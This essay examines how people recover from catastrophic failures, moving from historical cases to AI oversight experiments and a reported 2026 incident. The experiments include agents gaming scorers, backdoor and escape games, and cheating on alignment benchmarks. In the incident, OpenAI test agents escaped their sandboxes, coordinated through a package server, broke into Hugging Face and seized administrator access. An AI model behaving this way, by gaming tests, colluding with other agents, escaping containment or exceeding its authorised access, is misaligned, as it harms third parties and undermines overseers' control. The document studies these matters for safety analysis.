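The board never proved what went wrong. Controllers had turned off the transmitter for a planned 14 minutes to protect it while small explosive charges opened valves to pressurise the fuel tanks. They never heard from the probe again. The board considered 59 possible failures and judged one the most probable. During the 11-month flight, a gram or two of oxidiser may have seeped past two valves and condensed in cold pipes. When the charges opened the other valves, helium would have pushed it into the fuel line, where oxidiser and fuel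 ignite on contact. A burst pipe could then have sent the probe into a spin too fast for it to receive commands or charge its batteries. Yudkowsky says the explosion happened when the engine restarted, but the restart was not due until almost three days later.

Mars Observer's pipes and valves followed a design for Earth-orbiting satellites, whose pipes stay warm and are purged regularly. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that nobody at the contractor, JPL or NASA headquarters questioned the decision to leave the tanks unpressurised for longer. Glenn Cunningham, the project manager, conceded that with hindsight they had probably not analysed the new condition enough. JPL's own review board reached broadly similar findings, according to the laboratory's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*.

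Mars Observer is evidence that people trust a part because it worked in the past and overlook how much the conditions have changed. A developer who relies on a training method because it worked on weaker AI models could make the same mistake. Mars Observer is weaker evidence that people fail at new tasks however careful they are, because its team could have been more careful.

The controllers also made the failure harder to understand by turning off the transmitter. NASA's board concluded that they would very likely have learned the cause if they had left it on, and that they might have caught the fault before it became fatal if they had gone one step at a time. In one rescue attempt, they asked radio astronomers to listen for a separate beacon on the probe. This almost certainly could not have worked, because they had already sent commands to put the probe into a safe mode in which the beacon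 cannot be switched on. They realised this only months later.

Yudkowsky's third case, the fall of France in 1940, involved an intelligent opponent that could search for weak points, which a mechanical fault such as a leaking valve cannot do. France had built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, to prevent a sudden defeat. The line left gaps, including the wooded Ardennes, where commanders expected a German advance to take at least three days and more probably a week, according to Yudkowsky's essay. They also ignored war games suggesting that the Germans might get through. German forces reached the river Meuse on the third day of the offensive and crossed it on the fourth, and France signed an armistice six weeks later. The forts mostly held. Germany had originally planned its main attack further north but changed the plan the previous winter to exploit the weak point.

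But Allied armies, including French troops, drove the Germans out in 1944. They could do so because Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union still had armies and factories. A failure that reached every country would leave no outside power to help.

### Two disasters that people survived

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off its largest nuclear explosion, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, treats it as a case of outstanding scientists failing to foresee a deadly possibility. The scientists expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6.

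*Castle Bravo*, a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, says that the yield of 15 megatons was "not a total surprise" (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013). The scientists running the test had asked the designers for a maximum yield as well as a likely one, and the designers had thought 15 megatons was possible. The organisers used the maximum to plan how to protect people and the likely yield to plan how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, based the safe distances for aircraft on his own, even higher maximum. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

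These precautions did not protect the islanders. Fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours, about 665 residents received excessive doses of radiation, and US forces had to evacuate three atolls. At a briefing the night before, commanders had discussed one of the three, Rongelap, and decided that the winds were too slow to carry fallout that far. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have received fallout even if the yield had been as expected, because a smaller explosion would still have produced an enormous cloud at high altitude. If they are right, the mistake about lithium was not the one that caused most of the harm.

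Learning from the disaster was also complicated. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told the press that the wind had shifted unexpectedly, and his explanation became the popular one. But the scientists and weather officers at the site disagreed, because the important winds had differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that public anger about the fallout still contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

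People survived the error about lithium, but they could hardly have survived a mistake about whether a thermonuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. Nielsen notes that physicists investigated that question in 1946.

Specialists had described a dangerous flaw in the Chernobyl reactor's design before the 1986 accident. The reactor's control rods absorbed neutrons, which slowed the reaction, but each had a length of graphite below it. When operators lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there briefly sped up. Staff at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania, observed this effect in 1983. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, reviewed the accident again in 1992 and found that the designers had told other plants about the effect and promised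 changes, but had not made them. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur, but they did during a safety test on 26 April 1986, and the emergency shutdown probably helped to destroy the reactor.

The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year, and workers enclosed the ruined reactor in concrete and steel. Nobody could repair it, but engineers altered the control rods and fuel in the other reactors of the same type, one of which kept running at Chernobyl until December 2000. Planners at Bikini had allowed for a yield they thought unlikely, whereas people had known about a fault at Chernobyl for three years and left it in place. A warning about AI may not help much either unless somebody has the authority and a reason to act on it.

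### Repairs from a distance

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and soon found that its pictures were blurry. The manufacturer had polished the main mirror very accurately, but to the wrong shape. The edge was too flat by about a fiftieth of the width of a human hair, because a lens in the device that guided the polishing was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Other tests had shown signs of the error before launch. NASA's investigators reported in 1990 that the staff had dismissed these signs because they believed the faulty device was more accurate.

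In December 1993 astronauts flew to the Hubble telescope and, over five spacewalks, installed corrective optics and a new camera with its own correction. The repair was possible largely because NASA had, years earlier, put Hubble in an orbit the space shuttle could reach and designed its instruments so that astronauts could replace them. The fault was also unusually easy to correct because it did not change for three and a half years, so engineers could measure it and make optics with the opposite error.

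Engineers repaired Voyager 1 even though nobody could visit it. In November 2023 the probe, about 24 billion kilometres from Earth, began sending meaningless data. It could still receive commands, but each took about 22.5 hours to arrive. In March 2024 engineers obtained a copy of one onboard computer's memory and found that about 3% was corrupted, probably because a single chip had failed. Since they could not replace the chip, they divided the code it had held into pieces, stored the pieces elsewhere in the memory, and changed the rest of the program to match. The probe was sending readable reports on its own condition by April and usable data from all four of its working instruments by June.

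Viking 1 was far closer to Earth than Voyager 1, but engineers lost it because they could no longer communicate with it. Voyager 1's fault also stayed in one place. A fault that could copy itself could have kept spreading during the 45 hours between each command and the reply.

### Software that spreads

The nearest precedents for a fault that copies itself are computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without any action by users. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first on 2 November 1988. It infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to a rough but much-repeated estimate. The worm destroyed no files, but its copies piled up on infected machines until the machines could do little but run them. This happened because Morris had programmed one copy in seven to keep running even on a machine that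 was already infected, to prevent administrators from blocking the worm with a fake copy.

Programmers at Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere took the worm apart, found out how it spread and sent out fixes. The outbreak was largely over within days. Some sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which also kept the fixes from reaching them. A friend of Morris anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was in such disorder that they arrived too late to help much. Removal was otherwise easy, because restarting a computer cleared the worm and it could not return through a weakness that had been fixed. The internet was also small enough that many of its administrators knew one another.

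Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers, was much harder to remove. It appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a repair for the weakness it used. It turned off automatic updates and blocked the websites of security companies, cutting off the usual ways to repair an infected machine. Every day each infected machine generated a list of 250 internet addresses where the worm's creators might have left new instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, worked out the same addresses in advance and arranged to register or block them. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and let infected machines pass updates directly to one another.

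The coalition largely prevented Conficker's creators from using the machines they had infected. In its own review, it counted this as its main success and the failure to clean the machines as its main shortcoming. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten's *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later, long after the creators had abandoned the worm. National clean-up programmes had made no visible difference. Defenders could tolerate the remaining infections because Conficker did little without instructions from its creators, but a surviving copy of a rogue AI might not need instructions from anyone.

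In 2003 somebody released a computer worm to remove another worm, Blaster, which had begun spreading through Windows computers on 11 August. A week later the new worm, Welchia, entered machines through the same vulnerability, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Welchia is the closest precedent for hunter/killer AI, a proposed tool that would find and remove a rogue AI from the computers it has reached.

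Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but it searched for others to infect so aggressively that it overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and in September it interrupted the State Department's checks on visa applicants. It could download the repair for only some language versions of Windows, so it could infect a machine without fixing it. Its author had at least programmed it to delete itself from the start of 2004. None of this damage required Welchia to have goals of its own. A more capable program might search less aggressively, but it would still enter and restart other people's machines, and the owners could not easily tell it from an attack.

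### The four conditions compared

The table shows whether the conditions held for the people attempting the repair in each case. The ratings are rough, and "partly" covers a wide range.

| Case | Survivors with working tools | Intact channel for correction | Enough time | No intelligent opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viking 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | lost |
| Mars Observer | yes | no | no | yes | lost |
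| France, 1940 | mainly abroad | partly | no | no | occupied until 1944 |
| Castle Bravo | yes | yes | partly | yes | survived, with lasting harm |
| Chernobyl, reactor 4 | yes | no | no | yes | destroyed |
| Other reactors of that type | yes | yes | yes | yes | modified |
| Hubble | yes | yes | yes | yes | repaired |
| Voyager 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | repaired |
| Morris worm | yes | partly | yes | yes | almost entirely removed |
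| Conficker | yes | partly | yes | no | contained, never fully removed |
| Blaster, attacked by Welchia | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly removed, with new damage |

A rogue superintelligence that resisted correction would remove the fourth condition, and it could use its abilities to remove the others. Conficker is a primitive example of software attacking the channel for correction. A superintelligence could also shorten the time available by hiding until it was ready or by acting faster than people could respond. If it then killed people or took away their tools, nobody could use whatever channel and time remained.

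In most of these cases, an accident removed one or two of the four conditions for recovery and left the rest intact. Viking's engineers lost their radio link to the lander, but the fault did not affect the tracking stations. An opponent can attack all four conditions at once, so people should not count them as four separate chances of recovery.

Even so, a rogue AI might not remove every condition for recovery at once. Conficker's creators needed a working internet, so they had no reason to destroy it. Similarly, an AI that still depended on power stations run by people would have a reason to leave those people their tools, at least until it could replace the workers. If people noticed the AI during that period, they would have a better chance of recovering than they might expect against a superintelligence.

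The table's rows are a selection, as Yudkowsky's own cases are, so neither can be used to estimate odds. The table would look worse with more lost probes and better with routine software updates.

A complete list would not settle the matter either, because the failure rate depends on what one counts. Up to 1993 the United States had launched nine spacecraft to Mars and lost three. But according to Mudgway, tracking stations had sent 269,500 commands to the two Viking orbiters alone, so counting commands instead of missions would make fatal mistakes seem extremely rare. Both counts are accurate, but neither shows whether deploying a superintelligence is more like launching a new probe or sending one more command.

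Individual cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Voyager 1 disproves the claim that people can't repair a system they can't physically reach, and Viking 1 disproves the claim that a system is safe to deploy because its operators can always send an update. But the historical record can't show how often failures kill everyone, because nobody would survive to record such a failure. The record would contain only survivable disasters whether unsurvivable ones were impossible or had not happened yet.

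## Experiments in which AI systems supervise or correct AI systems

In an experiment, researchers can choose the conditions and count every failure, which they can't do when arguing from past disasters. They have no superintelligence to test, so they usually pair a weaker existing model, which stands in for people, with a stronger one, which stands in for the superintelligence. In 2026 some researchers also gave parts of alignment research to AI agents and measured the results.

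### A weak teacher and a strong student

In December 2023, members of OpenAI's superalignment team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), an early experiment of this kind, which tested whether a strong model could learn from a weak teacher without becoming equally weak. They trained a small model on the correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done with a perfect teacher.

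Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 90% if trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, or half the gap. If it copied all the teacher's mistakes, it would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

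The students nearly always did better than their teachers, but by how much depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, covering topics including ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was not much weaker, and almost nothing when it was very weak. They did worst at predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10%. This is the most worrying result, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well.

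Burns and colleagues improved the language results by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the typical share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies more on the student's judgement and less on the teacher's, so it would be a dangerous way to train a scheming student.

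Without this change, students tended to learn their teacher's errors. When the difference in ability was large, a student often improved at first and then got worse, sometimes before it had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

The researchers also tested a small version of the plan in which each AI generation helps to align the next. They used a chain of models of increasing size, each teaching the next, rather than having the weakest teach the strongest directly. This helped considerably in chess, only slightly on the language tasks, and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

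Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may be easier than the real problem in two ways. A superhuman model will probably have learned a lot about how people think, so it may imitate human errors more easily than their student models imitated a small model's errors. The students were also trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well. No such text exists for tasks beyond human ability, so a superhuman model's knowledge of them may be harder to draw out.

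### AI agents take up the problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the main task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned the share of the gap they had recovered.

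Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. This shows how much many cheap attempts can achieve when each receives a score. It does not show that one agent is a better researcher than one person, because the agents worked for a combined 800 hours and the two people only adjusted known methods.

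One of the agents' methods used the student's internal representations, in which similar examples lie close together. It favoured examples whose labels matched their neighbours' labels, combined this with three other signals, and trained the student on the best half of the examples. This recovered 75% of the gap. Wen and colleagues call the idea "alien", though they could still understand how it worked.

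The methods did not always work in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. The second best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on programming. When the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the best method may not have been tested at that scale.

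The agents also cheated. An agent would discover the hidden answers by changing its prediction for only one example and submitting again. If the score rose, the new prediction was right. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On programs, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers disqualified these entries, but none of them had predicted the tricks, and when they tried to close the loopholes, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

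Anthropic cautions that the team deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because a single score measures success. The company hopes that better ways of learning from weak teachers could eventually help train agents for fuzzy tasks, but the 97% figure does not measure progress towards that. The figure probably also overstates the method's quality, since the agents could check their work against the final test any number of times.

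### Guards and escape artists

In these experiments the student had no reason to work against its teacher. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied contests between a model that tries to evade oversight, which they call Houdini, and a usually weaker Guard that tries to stop it. They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives each side's chance of winning. If *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* is Houdini's, then

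probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

Equally rated players each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below Houdini wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues had many language models play both roles against one another. They rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini, because a model might be better at catching deception than at deceiving. To see how these skills depend on general ability, they compared these ratings with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. A 400-point gap there means people would choose the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

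The table describes the four games and gives the calculated chance of successful oversight when Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | What Houdini does | What the Guard does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | secretly eliminates other players and tries to avoid suspicion | five villagers discuss who the culprit is and vote | 13.5% |
| Debate | two debaters argue for opposite answers | judges which answer is right | 51.7% |
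| Backdoor Code | hides a harmful function in a program that still passes its tests | inspects the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | plays an AI trying to escape from an invented company | plays the company's monitor | 9.4% |

The 51.7% result for Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time, even though Debate looks much safer than the other games. More encouragingly, stronger models made better judges without becoming much more persuasive debaters. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than inspectors did, because stronger attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better.

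These success rates already assume the best possible chain of overseers. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller gaps in strength make each overseer more likely to succeed, but all of them have to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of their separate chances.

To illustrate when a chain helps, suppose the final Houdini is 600 points more capable than the first Guard, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. In one game, the rules give a Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, while in another the two are evenly matched.

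| Steps in the chain | Guard has a 400-point advantage | Even game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 41% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 44% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 43% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 27% | 0.015% |

When the overseer has the advantage, using three steps nearly doubles the chance of success, but further steps start to reduce it because there are more contests to lose. In the even game, any added step lowers the chance of success. A chain of overseers therefore helps only if the form of oversight already favours the overseer, and even then the best chain in this example fails more often than it succeeds.

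Engels and colleagues calculated what chains of models would achieve from the results of single contests, without having one model align the next. They treated the steps as independent but acknowledge that correlations between them could make errors more or less serious. The games are also artificial, because the models were instructed to misbehave and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. In Wargames, another language model decided what happened, and in 12% of the games it introduced the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate. The percentages are poor estimates of how often real oversight would fail, but the method shows which forms of oversight improve as the overseer becomes more capable.

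### Correcting ten known faults

By 2026 AI agents could also correct specific faults in other models' behaviour. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced political bias and two other kinds of fault with little human help. In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, were given ten faults to work on. The title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, makes a broader claim.

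| Fault | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | giving up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | obeying a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | obeying commands hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | taking harmful or secret action to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | stating what the model has otherwise indicated is false |
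| Hallucination | making claims that a given source does not support |
| Social bias | letting a person's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | revealing or using personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | satisfying a measure of success instead of the user's real aim |
| Concealing uncertainty | answering confidently without knowing |

Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then spent about half an hour training a small model of two to seven billion parameters. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five standard tests, and the agents used the score to choose their next method. They knew the names of the tests but could not see the questions, and they could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

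The scoring made it difficult for a method to score well by improving on one test while neglecting another. If a method closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on one test and 5% on a second, Chen and colleagues multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gives 20%. An ordinary average would give 42.5%. If any test showed no improvement, the overall score was zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

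For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's behaviour on a test they had not been told about. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost all comparisons using Petri, a tool in which an AI system converses with a model to try to provoke misconduct. But when the agents worked on only one test, their improvements did not carry over to others.

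To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

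Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. For three of the faults, no human idea both raised the safety score and passed the check for damage to other abilities. A researcher who saw such a result might well have been able to correct the method. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If the scores of 150 equally good methods varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best method would appear about eight points better than it really was.

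The agents also depended on human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a version of the same published approach, and removing the survey of earlier research reduced their result by nearly nine percentage points in a single trial. Giving an agent one of the 30 human ideas as a starting point made no clear difference. Agents may therefore not need people to direct them on problems like these, though they may still rely on existing human research.

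A check of 1,601 methods found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents made training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan from the AI system that had to approve it. That system and the one that confirmed suspected cheating both ran Claude Opus 4.8, as did the agents. If the model fails to recognize some kinds of cheating, the count will be too low. Chen and colleagues also note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

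In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained around 2,400 examples and brought the early version to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This experiment is closer than the others to the plan of using each generation of models to align the next, but the two models were nearly equal in ability. Petri was an independent check in the main experiment but not in this one, because Sonnet 5 worked directly to improve the Petri score.

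Good results on ten known faults are only weak evidence of good results on unknown ones. Anthropic notes that some failures are so rare or so new that nobody has a test for them, and that the team did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. An attempted takeover would be an extreme case, because people need a test for it before they have ever seen such an attempt.

### Research without a score

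The same model did much worse on research questions with no test score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet made public. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

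The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. After a few ways of detecting changes in the data failed, one agent concluded that no method using the model's internal workings would do better, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

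Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human authors had first considered, but abandoned them after small, unconvincing experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then kept the same approach for the remaining 110. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

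The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to one unusually lenient outside reviewer. So an AI supervisor can identify a serious problem, but the system it supervises may still not fix it. It is also unclear how good the reviewer was, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

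Some of the internal supervision worked better. Each main agent delegated tasks to helper agents and had instructions to check their work. Helpers invented or misreported results on five occasions, and the main agents caught all five. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had tried to deceive the reviewers.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had days to work, while the original authors had months, although the agents did not use all the time or money available. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some leading members of their team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the same problems appeared, although this agent used all of its $3,000 in just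 over two days.

Chen's agents could try 150 methods and keep the best because a program identified it, whereas Kirgis's agents had to judge whether an experiment was convincing and when to abandon an idea. Alignment research requires both kinds of work, and success at the first is a poor guide to how soon AI systems will be able to do the second.

### The companies' own figures

AI companies report that their systems already do a large share of their research and development. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise it. That same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" able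 to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26% estimate. The figures mostly describe how much work AI does rather than how much of it is right, and they do not separate alignment research from work on making AI more capable. Kirgis and colleagues mention another claim that outsiders would find hard to check. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but the 81-page document describing GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities and risks does not mention this.

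Such work will be harder for people to check if the systems doing it become less transparent. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model was harder to monitor.

### A known answer and a second chance

All these experiments had some way to judge the result. Burns and colleagues had the correct labels, Engels and colleagues knew which programs contained a backdoor, and Kirgis and colleagues could ask people who had spent months on the same question. Without such a check, a student model's disagreement with its teacher on a fifth of the examples could mean either that the student has surpassed the teacher or that it is making new mistakes. Supervisors may lack such a check on the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

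The researchers could also recover from their mistakes. When Wen's agents cheated in ways nobody had foreseen, the team studied the cheating, disqualified the results and changed the experiment. They could do this because, despite the cheating, they still controlled the computers, the scores and the decision to try again.

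## The escapes of AI agents in 2026 and how they were contained

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI looked for ways to cheat on a test, as Wen's agents had, but these agents broke into another company's computers to do it. The company, Hugging Face, announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported findings from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

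OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. The important facts for recovery are how long people took to notice, what they had to do to stop the agents, and whether they fixed the cause.

### A test that left its sandbox

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain hidden data. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computing environments without direct access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

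Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and agents given one of these kept looking for another way to pass. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another on a server that was only supposed to supply software packages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the server this way. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

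Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would also check the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers, so they set out to fool it. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, found access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. About 700 agents took part.

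Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to the summary of its investigation quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not read the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

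In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of its source code. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appear to be related to this test and a similar one.

Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, although OpenAI had trained its models to do so in other settings. They divided up jobs on the message board, and some pressed others to sacrifice their own results for the group. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. This suggests that we shouldn't count on AI agents to restrain one another. But nearly all these agents ran the same model and had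 the same goal, so their behaviour is only weak evidence about systems with conflicting goals.

### Two months of warnings

An earlier message board had begun on 12 May, when an agent left a note on the package server asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access around that time, but the activity continued.

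On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents kept using the server so heavily that it broke down late on 4 July, and responders discovered only then that agents had taken it over. They switched it off, replaced it with a clean installation and blocked the route the agents had used. But the managers responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and just after midnight agents were on the internet again.

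The clean installation removed everything agents had left on the server, but not what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that it had rewarded the model for similar tricks. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program got access to the original, copied it and received a good score. After the repair, agents running on the model found a new way to leave messages and a new way out. Responders who restore a computer after such an incident may therefore also have to retrain or discard the model that damaged it.

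### Who noticed, and who stopped the agents

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff were alerted to the break-in by a monitoring system that uses a language model to pick out serious signals from the daily noise. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody gave them enough priority or put them together in time. The break-in began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off the agents on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after its systems first leaked information to them. It later changed its alarms so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

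The attack had already shrunk by Monday, 13 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs, so the defenders were partly lucky. The remaining agents could still do harm. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 5,000 actions from 12 and 13 July, and agents copied its source code early on the 13th.

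OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its attacker had stolen the same keys. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

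Inside OpenAI, some of the agents also broke out of their container, the isolated unit in which they ran, on 19 July and took control of the machine it ran on. In a separate test, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage. They used these to regain administrator control of the package server, and then took over the group of cloud machines on which it ran. Eradication is hard because whatever one attacker leaves behind can help the next, even if the two have never been in contact.

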